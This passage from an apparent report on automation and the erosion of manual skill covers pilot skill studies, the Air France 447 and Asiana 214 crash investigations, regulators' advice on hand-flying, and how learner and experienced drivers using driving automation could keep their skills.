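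At the end, the group that had relied on the tablet had declined most and reported the highest workload. The group that always used the slide rule had declined least, and the alternating group was in between. The tablet users had worked on the same problems every two weeks, so practice with an automated aid was not enough to maintain their skill with the manual method. This supports the view that automation can cause a loss of thinking skill. But the students had only just learned the manual method, so part of the gap may exist because those who kept using it had more chance to improve.

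A study for the US Federal Aviation Administration shows how easily an existing weakness could be mistaken for skill decay. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight current airline pilots with eight who had not flown for six to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Each pilot flew from Phoenix to Los Angeles in a simulator of the aircraft they were qualified on, either an Airbus A320 or a Boeing 737.

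Pilots who had been away had the most trouble remembering how the automated systems worked together and where to find information in the flight management computer. They were also slower to gather information and make estimates. They remembered the local terrain and the standard flight profile well. One pilot, away for more than a year, said they "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

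Half of the 24 pilots, however, entered the instructions for a holding pattern wrongly, and the current pilots did no better than those who had been away. If the researchers had tested only the pilots who had been away, they might have blamed the errors on the absence. Some of the navigation errors in Casner's experiment could likewise have occurred without any loss of skill.

The FAA study examined time away from flying rather than automation, and it had only four pilots of each aircraft type in each group. But it suggests that pilots' knowledge of the automation can fade. A driver returning to a Level 2 car after a long break might likewise forget when the system switches itself off.

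### Why other studies found worse hand flying

Casner and colleagues found control skills "mostly intact", while the studies in the previous section found that long-haul pilots flew less precisely and that many pilots fell below a licence standard. Most of this conflict comes from differences in the tasks researchers set, what they counted as an error and which pilots they tested.

| Study | Task without guidance | Measure of poor flying | Pilots |
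|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | Arrival, approach and missed approach along a programmed route | Off the end of the scale, or more than 10 knots or 300 feet out | 16 volunteers |
| *Flying the Needles* | Instrument approach | Average distance from the ideal path | 126, chosen at random |
| Ebbatson | Approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down | Examiner's score and recorded flight data | 66 |
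| Gillen | Five unannounced manoeuvres without a map | Grade against the licence standard | 30 |

The error threshold matters most for the approach. Casner's team counted a deviation from the landing beams as an error only when the marker reached the end of its scale, about two dots from the centre on most airliners. The long-haul captains in Munich averaged 0.8 dots above the glide slope at their worst point, so by Casner's measure most of them would have flown without an error. The Munich researchers measured every deviation, so they could detect a loss of precision long before it became dangerous.

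Harder tasks, such as Ebbatson's approach on one engine, also leave less margin for error. Casner's pilots did worst in the missed approach, their busiest phase. Gillen's pilots did worst at holding, where they must picture their position and plan a turn while controlling the aircraft. Some of their low grades may therefore reflect poor navigation rather than poor manual control.

Casner's volunteers had spent 27% of their flying time, an average of about 4,800 hours each, in aircraft without a flight management computer. Casner and colleagues warn that their result assumes thorough early training and may not hold for pilots who get less of it. They found no link between recent practice and control errors, but only two pilots practised on raw data, so they could hardly have detected one. The lack of a link therefore does little to weaken Ebbatson's and the Munich team's evidence that recent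 practice matters.

Together, the studies are consistent with a modest loss of precision that rarely takes experienced pilots outside safe limits on a routine approach, but may do so when they have a lot to do at once.

### Which driving skills are alike?

Inside Science reported in 2014 that Casner's team was starting to study driving. Steering within a lane and braking smoothly are the obvious counterparts of a pilot's control skills. After years of practice, drivers do both with little thought. If the comparison holds, a commuter who has used automation for eight months should still steer adequately in the fog, perhaps weaving a little more.

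In driving, the closest counterparts of navigating and finding faults are tasks that require the driver to understand the situation and reason from it. Examples are remembering that a motorcycle is in the blind spot, planning a lane change before an exit, judging a safe speed when visibility drops, and working out why the car is pulling to the left. The commuter might hold the lane well but take too long to realise that the faint red lights ahead come from a stationary queue.

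Nobody has tested this comparison by giving long-term users of driving automation both kinds of task with the automation off. The comparison is hardest to apply to hazard perception. Casner and colleagues counted scanning the instruments as a control skill, and pilots retained it. Drivers might likewise keep the habit of scanning the road while becoming worse at interpreting unusual scenes. However, experienced drivers recognise many hazards almost at once, without the deliberate reasoning a pilot needs to fly a VOR approach, so their hazard perception may last as well as their steering. They also practise it whenever they drive by hand, whereas Casner's pilots had stopped using VORs completely.

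If the monitoring explanation is right, then among people who have used Level 2 for the same number of hours, those who watch the road should stay better at anticipating hazards when driving manually than those who look at their phones. The two groups should steer about equally well. Researchers could test this by using in-car cameras to record where drivers look over several months. They would need to measure hazard perception before and after, because careful drivers may watch the road more and may already have been better at spotting hazards.

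## Two airline crashes and the guidance on manual flying

Simulator studies can show how pilots fly without automation, but not how often a loss of skill leads to a crash, so writers on automation often turn to two accidents, Air France 447 and Asiana 214. PACTS uses the Air France crash to illustrate its "acute" effect, trouble taking back control during a journey, and the Asiana crash to illustrate its "chronic" effect, a gradual change in skills and expectations. The investigators' findings only partly fit these labels.

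### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorders.

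Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at ten past two, followed by the system controlling the engines. The flight computers switched to a backup mode without their usual protection against a stall. The false airspeed readings lasted 29 seconds on one pilot's display and at most 61 seconds on the other's.

The co-pilot at the controls had to keep the wings level, hold the nose near its cruising angle and set suitable thrust. Even in the backup mode, the aircraft would have stayed practically level without any nose-up or nose-down input. Instead, he moved the sidestick from side to side, almost to its limits, and raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees to 11 in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, but he did not lower the nose enough.

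Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The co-pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose, and neither man mentioned the warning. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

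The warning's design made recovery harder. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data that triggered the warning, so the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could therefore set it off again. At least twice, the co-pilot seems to have reacted by pulling the nose back up.

The BEA concluded that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in hand-flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised stalls in a simulator at low altitude, knowing the warning was coming. Pilots did not hand-fly at cruising height on ordinary flights. Surprise also played a major role, and the cockpit displays showed no message that the speed readings disagreed. The co-pilot may have thought he was flying too fast, or that the aircraft could not stall.

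He had made only one landing in the previous 30 days, fewer than the average for the long-haul pilots in the Munich experiments. But landings give little practice at flying in thin air at 35,000 feet, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller. The BEA came closest to describing lost skill when it cited an internal Air France review, which found that the flying abilities of long-haul pilots, and of pilots trained from scratch for the airline, were "sometimes poor". Some of those pilots may have lost skill, but others may always have flown poorly.

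### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco in good visibility with 307 people on board. The glide slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge their descent without it. The pilot flying was a captain training on the 777 under an instructor. He had nearly 9,800 flying hours but only 43 in a 777, according to ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*.

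The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The aircraft was too high five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft climb instead, because it was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that this put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled speed.

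The pilot now had to control both the descent and the speed. At 500 feet, the aircraft was at its proper approach speed of 137 knots, but it was sinking at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700, with the engines still at idle. Asiana's rules called for the crew to abandon the landing at that point. The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it no longer had the speed or power to do so. The instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, according to the NTSB staff presentation *Operational Factors*. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

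The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot accidentally switched off automatic speed control, nobody watched the airspeed closely enough, and the crew abandoned the landing too late. It also cited contributing factors, including the complexity of the automation, poor descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, weak communication and supervision, inadequate training in visual approaches, and fatigue.

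According to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot believed that the automation would resume controlling the speed after he overrode it, and that a built-in feature would in any case keep the aircraft above a safe minimum speed. That feature did not work in HOLD. If the crew had turned off both pilots' flight directors at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to holding 137 knots, but they turned them off separately, and one was always on.

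The NTSB also found that he had too little practice flying by hand. Asiana told pilots to make full use of the automation, and crews usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB concluded that if he had hand-flown the 777 more in training, he would "most likely" have noticed the falling speed and added power. Its staff said he was "experienced but lacked critical flying skills". This was his first visual approach without a glide slope outside a simulator. He had barely begun to learn to fly the 777 by hand, so he could hardly have lost that skill, though his general flying ability may have declined over the years before.

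The table sorts the findings by the kind of failure they point to.

| Possible failure | Air France 447 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Suspected among the airline's pilots, but not shown for this crew | Too little manual practice, but no evidence that the pilot had once flown better |
| Skill never trained | Hand-flying at high altitude | Too little training in visual approaches |
| Surprise | A major factor | Not among the named causes |
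| Misunderstood automation | Possible confusion about stall protection | Wrong beliefs about the autothrottle |

### Why a crash does not measure erosion

Both crashes fit the erosion argument well, because the pilots let automation do most of the flying and flew badly when it stopped helping. But the same thing would have happened if they had never been able to do the task, and there is rarely a record of how well the pilots in an accident flew before years of automated flying.

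Crash reports also leave out the pilots who coped. Before 2009, other crews of similar Airbuses had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. The BEA found that these crews, too, had failed to apply the emergency procedure, and that nearly all who heard the stall warning thought it irrelevant. But they had not strayed dangerously from their flight path. They had also relied on autopilot for nearly all their flying at cruising height. Even if automation had eroded their skills, they still had enough to hold the aircraft steady. Similarly, the Asiana captain's colleagues worked under the same automation policy, and investigators found gaps in other Asiana pilots' knowledge of the autothrottle.

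Investigators look for anything that might prevent the next accident, so they list factors without estimating how much each contributed. A crash can also have several necessary causes, so that removing any one of them would have prevented it. Better training, a clearer display or a different warning might each have saved Air France 447. The NTSB's conclusion that more manual flying practice would "most likely" have helped the Asiana 214 pilot is an expert judgement that nobody can test.

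Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills in an Automated Cockpit Environment*, examined 73 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which crews of commercial jets lost control in flight. In 41 of them (56%), the reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or improper control inputs. This category is too broad to show that skills had faded, because a startled pilot may recognise a problem late and a pilot who was never trained for it may move the controls wrongly. The count also has no comparison group of pilots who regularly fly by hand.

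### What the regulators recommend

The investigators could recommend changes but not require them. The BEA asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to require regular exercises in recognising and recovering from stalls, including at high altitude, and to add surprise to simulator training. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to provide more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights, and to reply within 90 days.

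Six months before the Asiana crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). It reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, but gave no figures. It encouraged airlines to let pilots practise manual flying when workload was low and outside the band of cruising altitudes where aircraft fly with reduced vertical spacing. Air France 447 was flying inside that band, so this practice would not have prepared its crew for the task they faced.

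The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a second alert, went further by recommending that airlines encourage pilots to hand-fly entire departures and arrivals at least periodically, and potentially whole flights where feasible and permitted. It recommended that captains decide case by case, considering weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advised against blanket rules, such as never hand-flying at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. Both alerts are advisory.

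The current American guidance is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that keeps this advice and adds more on training. It recommends that airlines:

- make sure every pilot can fly the aircraft by hand at any time, even for a whole flight;
- give pilots on long flights with extra crew enough time at the controls;
- test pilots with unexpected situations, because familiar exercises may not reveal their true skill.

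One suggested exercise is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight directors, autothrust or help from air traffic control. The Asiana pilot found a similar task difficult. The FAA also links errors in abnormal situations to weak thinking skills. Casner's team similarly found that pilots navigated and diagnosed faults less well than they controlled the aircraft.

The circular states that it does not have the force of law, but it lists some manoeuvres that separate regulations require US airlines to include in training, including stall recovery, hand-flown departures and arrivals, and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, as the Air France crew had to do. Airlines and captains decide how much pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. Leonidov says that current requirements do not specifically call for manual practice more often than the annual proficiency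 checks.

EASA is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, a safety bulletin first issued in April 2013 and revised in June 2025, it encourages airlines to consider emphasising manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It asks them to specify suitable conditions for this in their manuals. It notes that the FAA's circular allows for extensive hand-flying in normal operations, but says airlines should first assess carefully when pilots can practise with passengers on board. The bulletin is not mandatory, and EASA decided the concern did not warrant a binding safety directive.

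Some caution about manual flying is reasonable. EASA credits automation with making routine flying more precise and reducing errors, so switching it off may make that flight less precise and more prone to error, while the benefit may come years later or never. The airlines EASA oversees have very different policies. Some require full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

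### When monitoring discourages practice

A 2025 survey suggests that some airlines do not know how well their pilots fly by hand. Sunjoo Advani, president of International Development of Technology, presented the results at an airline training conference in a talk developed with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that Advani's firm surveyed heads of training, training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers).

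About seven airlines, or 30% of respondents, admitted limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. One airline more or fewer would change that figure by more than four percentage points. All the European airlines said they knew how proficient their pilots were, but Advani questioned some of the answers because safety departments, rather than training departments, were monitoring the pilots. Four airlines, about 17%, trained manual flying only in simulators.

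Airlines use flight-data monitoring software to check recordings for deviations from set limits, such as an approach that is too fast. According to the survey comments, pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that a deviation will show up in the data and make them look bad. Less experienced pilots also tended to practise hand-flying less. Some airlines discouraged or banned it on passenger flights.

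This is weak evidence about how common the fear is. The respondents were managers describing pilots, Halldale does not report how many mentioned it, and a sample of about 22 airlines may not represent the industry. But the problem is plausible. An autopilot usually holds a path more precisely than a person does, so as long as it works, a pilot who never disconnects it will have a cleaner record than one who practises.

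Monitoring is also one of the few ways to find out whether skills are fading. EASA recommends using flight data to see how manual flying affects the number and size of deviations, and adjusting policy accordingly. For a fair comparison, an airline would have to compare pilots' hand-flown approaches with their own earlier ones, rather than with those flown by autopilot. It could also give the results to instructors rather than use them to single out pilots. Advani reported an analysis from one non-European airline in which 25% to 30% of pilots began to use significant rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This points to a specific habit that instructors could correct, though it doesn't show whether the pilots once flew better.

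### What works, and what drivers could use

Nobody appears to have tested whether the official advice preserves skill, for example by comparing similar airlines before and after they encouraged more hand-flying. The best support for the advice comes from the studies by Ebbatson and the Munich team, in which pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately. Mengelkoch's students regained their control skills within a few flights, so refresher training can restore at least some lost handling skill. Neither result shows how much practice an airline pilot needs, which may be why the FAA avoids quotas.

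Leonidov tries to calculate this with a formula in which skill fades exponentially. It assumes that thinking skills fall by about 30% in four months without practice, so a pilot would reach Leonidov's minimum of 80% in about two and a half months. But Leonidov attributes the 30% to Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot only once and so could not have measured a decline over four months. The resulting schedule is therefore no better supported than an expert's guess.

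Training pilots for surprises is also promising, because regulators and investigators found that familiar exercises prepare them poorly for unfamiliar failures. Leonidov cites three works as evidence that realistic automation failures in training help maintain skill, but one of them, Bainbridge's 1983 essay, contains no measurements.

Private drivers can already use one of the tools the FAA recommends, because they can switch the automation off on almost any trip without asking an employer. Regular practice at manual driving resembles the remedy the NTSB proposed for Asiana, and it suits skills that come up in ordinary driving, such as judging the gap to a slowing car.

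Routine manual practice would help less in a failure like the one on Air France 447. The automation stopped because bad weather had disabled its sensors, so the pilots had to take over when flying was hardest. The commuter in the fog faces the same problem. A driver can practise steering on a clear morning, but cannot safely rehearse a sudden takeover in fog with stationary traffic ahead. Airlines use simulators for such rare emergencies, and regulators can make the sessions compulsory, but private drivers generally have no equivalent.

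Carmakers could address the kind of misunderstanding that contributed to the Asiana crash. In a car, a driver might switch off speed control by accident and wait for the car to brake. A clear signal when a function stops, and controls that work as drivers expect, would help even people who never practise manual driving. Monitoring could also help if it compared each person's manual driving over several years. But if an insurer used the same data to raise premiums every time someone braked hard or drifted in the lane, drivers would have the same reason as the pilots in the survey to leave the automation on.

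## Learner drivers and ways to keep drivers in practice

Nearly everyone in the driving studies described so far learned to drive by hand and started using automation later. Someone who learns in a car that automatically keeps its lane and following distance may never acquire the skills that an older driver could lose. Weißgerber, Grattenthaler and Hoffmann (2019), in *Einfluss zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung auf Fahrkompetenz und Fahrkompetenzerwerb*, examined this possibility for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute.

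They reviewed existing research and held a workshop in Munich in September 2015 with driving instructors' associations, researchers and older people representing experienced drivers. They did not measure anyone's driving, so their conclusions are expert judgements. They wrote that drivers could use sustained automation only on motorways and for parking at that time, but Tesla owners now use it in cities as well.

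### Learning with the car's help

Weißgerber and colleagues warn that learners who always drive with continuous automation, meaning systems that steer or control speed for long stretches, may never acquire the skills these systems replace. They take an example from Sturzbecher and colleagues' 2014 study of the German driving test. A learner whose car always steers itself into parking spaces gets little practice at steering into them. If the learner also relies on the distance sensors, they never get into the habit of looking round before reversing. Later, in a car without the system, the new driver may be so busy steering that they overlook or even injure someone.

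The German researchers apply the same reasoning to automation at Level 2 and above. They advise driving schools to do part of a learner's training without such systems, and to teach each task both with and without the system until every car has it.

A learner who takes at least some lessons by hand avoids the extreme case, so the greater danger may come after the test. New drivers keep learning after they get their licence, and at first they crash more often because they are inexperienced. Someone who lets automation do the motorway driving from the first month stops practising when the skill is only half formed. Research on overlearning suggests that such a skill would fade sooner than one built up over twenty years, and the Salzburg questionnaire on breaks from driving suggested the same.

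The workshop experts were more hopeful about simpler aids. A lane-departure warning shows learners when they drift, and some instructors already used such aids in lessons. With adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance, a learner could practise steering while the car controls the speed, or the other way round, until the instructor thinks they are ready to do both. A learner could also watch the car park itself while the instructor explains each step.

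The instructors thought that adaptive cruise control could help teach a good following distance. The convoy and Leeds experiments make this plausible, because drivers in them followed more closely after the automation had kept a short gap. For the same reason, a system that follows too closely could teach a bad habit. The instructors also warned that using assistance often overwhelms learners, who are still concentrating on basic control. Many learners did not want the car to park for them, because they wanted to learn to do it themselves.

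The experts thought experienced drivers might lose skill but did not reach a clear view. They were not very worried about drivers getting worse at keeping their lane, speed and distance on motorways, and considered a loss of parking skill more serious. The Australian drivers in the interview study also talked mostly about parking. Weißgerber and colleagues say it is unclear how far experienced drivers' physical skills would decline, and whether drivers would regain them after returning to manual driving.

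Their concern about physical skills fits poorly with their evidence. They conclude from aviation research, including Mengelkoch's experiment, that hand-eye coordination needs only occasional practice and that thinking skills need much more. On that evidence, the greater worry should be whether drivers can still read a difficult traffic situation.

### An experiment with assisted learners

No published experiment appears to have taught some new drivers with automation and others by hand, then tested both groups with the automation off. The nearest evidence comes from Volz's slide-rule experiment and Miller's lane-keeping study, in which people who relied on an aid did worse than those who had practised by hand throughout.

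In *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues from Stanford, UCLA and the Toyota Research Institute tested whether a car can help learners without preventing them from learning. They studied shared control, in which the driver and the computer both steer and control the speed. The usual method, blending, combines their commands in fixed proportions. At an assistance level of 0.8, the computer's commands count for 80% and the driver's for 20%. A learner who takes a bend well with this help may wrongly conclude that their own steering was good.

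Proximal state nudging guides learners towards situations where they have most to learn. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can manage with help but not yet alone. The method works as follows:

1. The computer estimates how "learnable" each situation is, where a situation is a combination of position, direction and speed. It compares how well learners do from that point with help and without it. A large difference gives a score near 1. A small difference gives a low score, because the situation is either so easy that help adds nothing or so hard that help is not enough.
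2. It reduces its assistance where learnability is high, by multiplying the assistance level by one minus the score. For example, if the level is 0.8 and the score is 0.75, the level falls to 0.2, and the learner does most of the driving.
3. It generates several possible paths for the next stretch.
4. It scores each path, giving half the weight to average learnability and half to how well the path achieves the task, such as a fast lap.
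5. It takes the first step along the path with the highest score, then repeats the process from the new position.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one path scores 0.8 for learnability and 0.5 for the task, while another scores 0.2 and 0.9. The averages are 0.65 and 0.55, so the computer chooses the first path, although the second would give a better lap.

Srivastava and colleagues first tried the method on software learners that had to land a simulated spacecraft. These learners later flew better on their own than software that had learned with three other kinds of assistance or with none. The team then tested 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Thirty did a racing task and 30 did parallel parking. In each task, ten people practiced with nudging, ten with blending at 0.8, and ten without help. Everyone drove unaided before and after the practice so the researchers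 could measure each person's improvement.

| | Racing | Parallel parking |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One lap of a two-mile track, as fast as possible | Park in a 13-metre gap quickly and without collisions |
| Practice | Two laps | Four attempts |
| Nudging compared with blending | About five times the improvement in lap time | Up to seven times the improvement, mainly from an unfamiliar starting angle |
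| Nudging compared with practice alone | Smoother driving, closer to an expert's, but a smaller improvement in lap time | More improvement, again mainly from an unfamiliar angle |
| Collisions during practice | Fewer than half as many as with practice alone | Fewer than 60% as many as with practice alone, but more than with blending |

The experiment supports the German warning in one respect, since people who practised with the computer doing most of the work learned little that they could use alone. But blending at 0.8 is heavy assistance, and lighter blending might have taught them more. The large multiples should also be read with caution, because they compare nudging with a group that may have barely improved. Improvements of seven seconds and one second give the same multiple as improvements of 0.7 and 0.1 seconds.

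Drivers who practiced without help had the best lap times but more collisions. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these drivers concentrated on speed and neglected smooth control. Nudging is therefore most useful where mistakes during practice have serious consequences.

The experiments tested learning, not decay, although the paper's subtitle refers to reducing skill atrophy, its term for a gradual decline under AI assistance. Sessions lasted about an hour, and the researchers did not bring anyone back later. They say longer studies should test how well people retain what they learned. An experienced driver who has let a car steer for two years may need something quite different from a student on a racetrack.

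The method also seems better suited to a simulator or an empty car park than to public roads. On the racetrack, estimated learnability was highest near a fast, tight turn, and a car that guided its owner towards such places would expose other people to the owner's mistakes. The method also needs a competent automatic driver and recordings of people driving with and without help. The researchers had to collect 272 parking attempts from 17 novices before they could begin the parking experiment.

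### What three pilots suggested

The Salzburg and Luxembourg researchers behind the MaDSAV project looked for remedies in aviation. For *What we can learn from pilots for handovers and (de)skilling*, Trösterer, Meschtscherjakov and colleagues (2017) held in-depth interviews with three pilots. They asked how pilots hand control to the autopilot and take it back, what information they need then, how they react in critical situations, and how they train for handovers and keep up their flying skills.

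The researchers concluded from the answers that car designers should make the state of the automation obvious, put the essential driving information on one main display, and encourage drivers to trust the system only as much as it deserves. They also recommended better driver training. In *Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving*, the team added that drivers should repeatedly practise taking over and that it should be clear whether the driver or the car is responsible.

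Three interviews can produce good ideas, but they cannot show how common the pilots' methods are or whether they work. Most of the recommendations also concern the handover. A clear display would help a driver who, like the Asiana crew, does not realise that the automation has switched off, but not one who can no longer judge a closing gap. Of the recommendations, training bears most directly on manual skill.

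In an interview with scilog, Alexander Meschtscherjakov compared drivers with pilots, who have to pass regular tests and fly a certain number of hours by hand. He said the equivalent for cars would be to make sure that people drive manually for a certain amount of time, but he expected drivers to accept this less readily than pilots, for whom flying is a job.

### Driving by hand on purpose

Drivers can practise, as some airline pilots do, by leaving the automation off for part of a journey. The evidence that this would help is indirect and comes mainly from Ebbatson's study of pilots and Volz's slide-rule experiment. No experiment appears to have assigned long-term users of driving automation to regular manual practice and compared them with users who did none.

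The main cost is safety. If automation makes driving safer, a driver who switches it off gives up that benefit for those kilometres. A simple calculation shows how much practice would have to achieve to make up for this. All the figures in it are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy:

- a driver covers 15,000 km a year, and automation could handle 10,000 of them;
- people driving by hand have two crashes per million kilometres;
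- automation reduces that rate by 20%, to 1.6 per million;
- the driver does 1,000 of the 10,000 km by hand to stay in practice.

The practice then causes 1,000 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0004 extra crashes a year, or one a year among 2,500 such drivers. To be worthwhile, it has to prevent at least that many crashes at other times. Suppose the driver faces one difficult takeover a year, like the commuter's in the fog, and would have a 1% chance of crashing in it without practice. Practice would have to cut that risk to 0.96% or lower.

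The result depends heavily on how much safer automation is and how often difficult takeovers occur. The table shows how far the 1% risk would have to fall for 1,000 km of practice to break even.

| Assumed benefit of automation | One difficult takeover a year | One every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% fewer crashes | To 0.96% | To 0.6% |
| 80% fewer crashes | To 0.84% | Cannot break even |

In the bottom right-hand case, practice causes 0.0016 extra crashes a year, while all the driver's difficult takeovers together cause only 0.001, so practice would add crashes overall even if it made every takeover perfect. The case for manual practice therefore weakens as automation gets safer and hands back control less often, although drivers would then also be more out of practice when they had to take over.

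The calculation leaves out any improvement in the 5,000 km that the driver already covers by hand. At two crashes per million kilometres, the driver would have 0.01 crashes a year over that distance, so making it 4% safer would also offset the 0.0004. But 5,000 km a year is already a good deal of practice, and another 1,000 km might add little. Someone who uses automation from door to door has more to gain from practice.

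Drivers can make practice less risky by practising in daylight on familiar roads. That would maintain steering and distance control, but would do less to prepare them for fog. They can also avoid an extra takeover by driving the first ten minutes on the motorway by hand and then switching on the automation. If they instead take over halfway, after half an hour of watching a film, they have to practise before they are fully aware of the traffic around them.

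A carmaker could build practice into the car, for example by letting owners use automation only if they had driven a set distance by hand that month. This would reach people who would never practise by choice, but many of them would resent losing a function they had paid for, and some would buy a different car. A fixed quota would also treat all drivers alike, whether they use automation for ten hours a year or ten hours a week. The FAA discourages such quotas for pilots because of a lack of scientific evidence, and there is even less evidence for drivers.

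### Prompts and rewards

A car could instead encourage manual driving without requiring it. Meschtscherjakov's team proposed a game in which drivers earn points for driving by hand at night or in heavy rain. Such a game would cost little and could direct people towards the conditions they practise in least.

The objection is that the points would reward people for driving by hand when driving is most dangerous. By the calculation above, a thousand kilometres in heavy rain would be riskier than the same distance on a clear morning, and a keen player might make extra trips to earn points. Awarding points for judging distances well in ordinary traffic would be safer, though the car would need to measure this reliably.

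The team also worked on a checklist for takeovers, modelled on the procedures pilots follow after an error message. Like the hazard reminder in the Nottingham commuting experiment, it could correct a habit such as not checking the mirrors, but drivers would still need practice to maintain their skills.

### Refresher training and tests

Most studies of driver training teach people how to use automation, not how to drive without it. RAC's *Could smart cars send drivers back to school?* describes a University of Nottingham experiment in which drivers trained on their responsibilities in an automated car did better in safety tests than drivers given only an operating manual. The European project HADRIAN reported that tutoring improved drivers' skills, based on demonstrations with 32 participants in three vehicles, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. AAA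 Foundation's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding* (2025) also covers how well drivers understand and use assistance systems.

This training would help a driver who does not know when the system switches itself off, and it may be the most useful kind for Level 2 users now. To find out whether a course can restore drivers' ability to brake smoothly or anticipate a pedestrian, researchers would need to test their manual driving before the course, just after it and several months later.

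Drivers could practise rare emergencies in a simulator, where mistakes harm nobody. LIST described plans to give participants in Luxembourg and Austria a steering wheel and a computer-based simulator at home. Home equipment is much cheaper than the simulators airlines use, but a driver sitting at a desk does not feel the car brake or slide. Home practice may help drivers more with noticing hazards than with recovering from a skid.

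Compulsory refresher tests would reach drivers who overrate their own skill, but they would be expensive. Suppose a country tested 40 million licence holders for one hour every five years. It would need eight million hours of testing a year, or about 5,300 full-time examiners, assuming each tested for 1,500 hours a year. Testing only heavy users of automation would cost much less, but the authorities would need to know who they were.

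A short test might also miss the skills that matter most. Ebbatson's pilots had all just passed a licence check, yet some flew a demanding approach only tolerably. Drivers would probably also prepare for the test, which would restore some skill for a few weeks, so the result wouldn't show how they drive the rest of the time.

### Licensing rules

A licensing authority can ensure that new drivers learn to drive by hand by requiring it in the test. In Germany, according to the instructors at the 2015 workshop, candidates could use cruise control and adaptive cruise control during the practical test, so they could let the car control speed and distance for part of it. Examiners counted mistakes in operating these systems as driving mistakes. The experts advised against including lane-departure warnings, which only point out the candidate's mistakes.

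Sturzbecher and colleagues saw no urgent need to write detailed rules on assistance systems into law, and did not think it possible. They proposed that the testing organisations draw up common guidelines for examiners and update them as the technology changes. This is quicker than legislation, but it leaves open how much a candidate must do without help.

Opinions also differ in the Netherlands. A 2020 analysis described by SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, drew on published research and consultations with interested organisations. It concluded that special training for drivers of partly self-driving cars could be worthwhile but did not have to be part of driving lessons or licence requirements. However, Dutch driving examiners unanimously agreed that attention should also go to driving with the most common assistance systems.

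Both positions concern learning to use the systems. Lesson time is limited, so practice with adaptive cruise control could take time from manual driving, which learners need more if Weißgerber and colleagues are right. A driving test could cover both skills by having candidates drive one stretch of road with assistance and a similar stretch without it, so the examiner could see whether they can supervise the car and whether they can drive it themselves.

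A licence test of manual driving would help ensure that new drivers acquire the skill, because nobody could get a licence without showing some ability to drive by hand. It would not stop that skill from declining in later years, and a single drive would rarely include the fog, skids or sudden stops in which drivers most need it.
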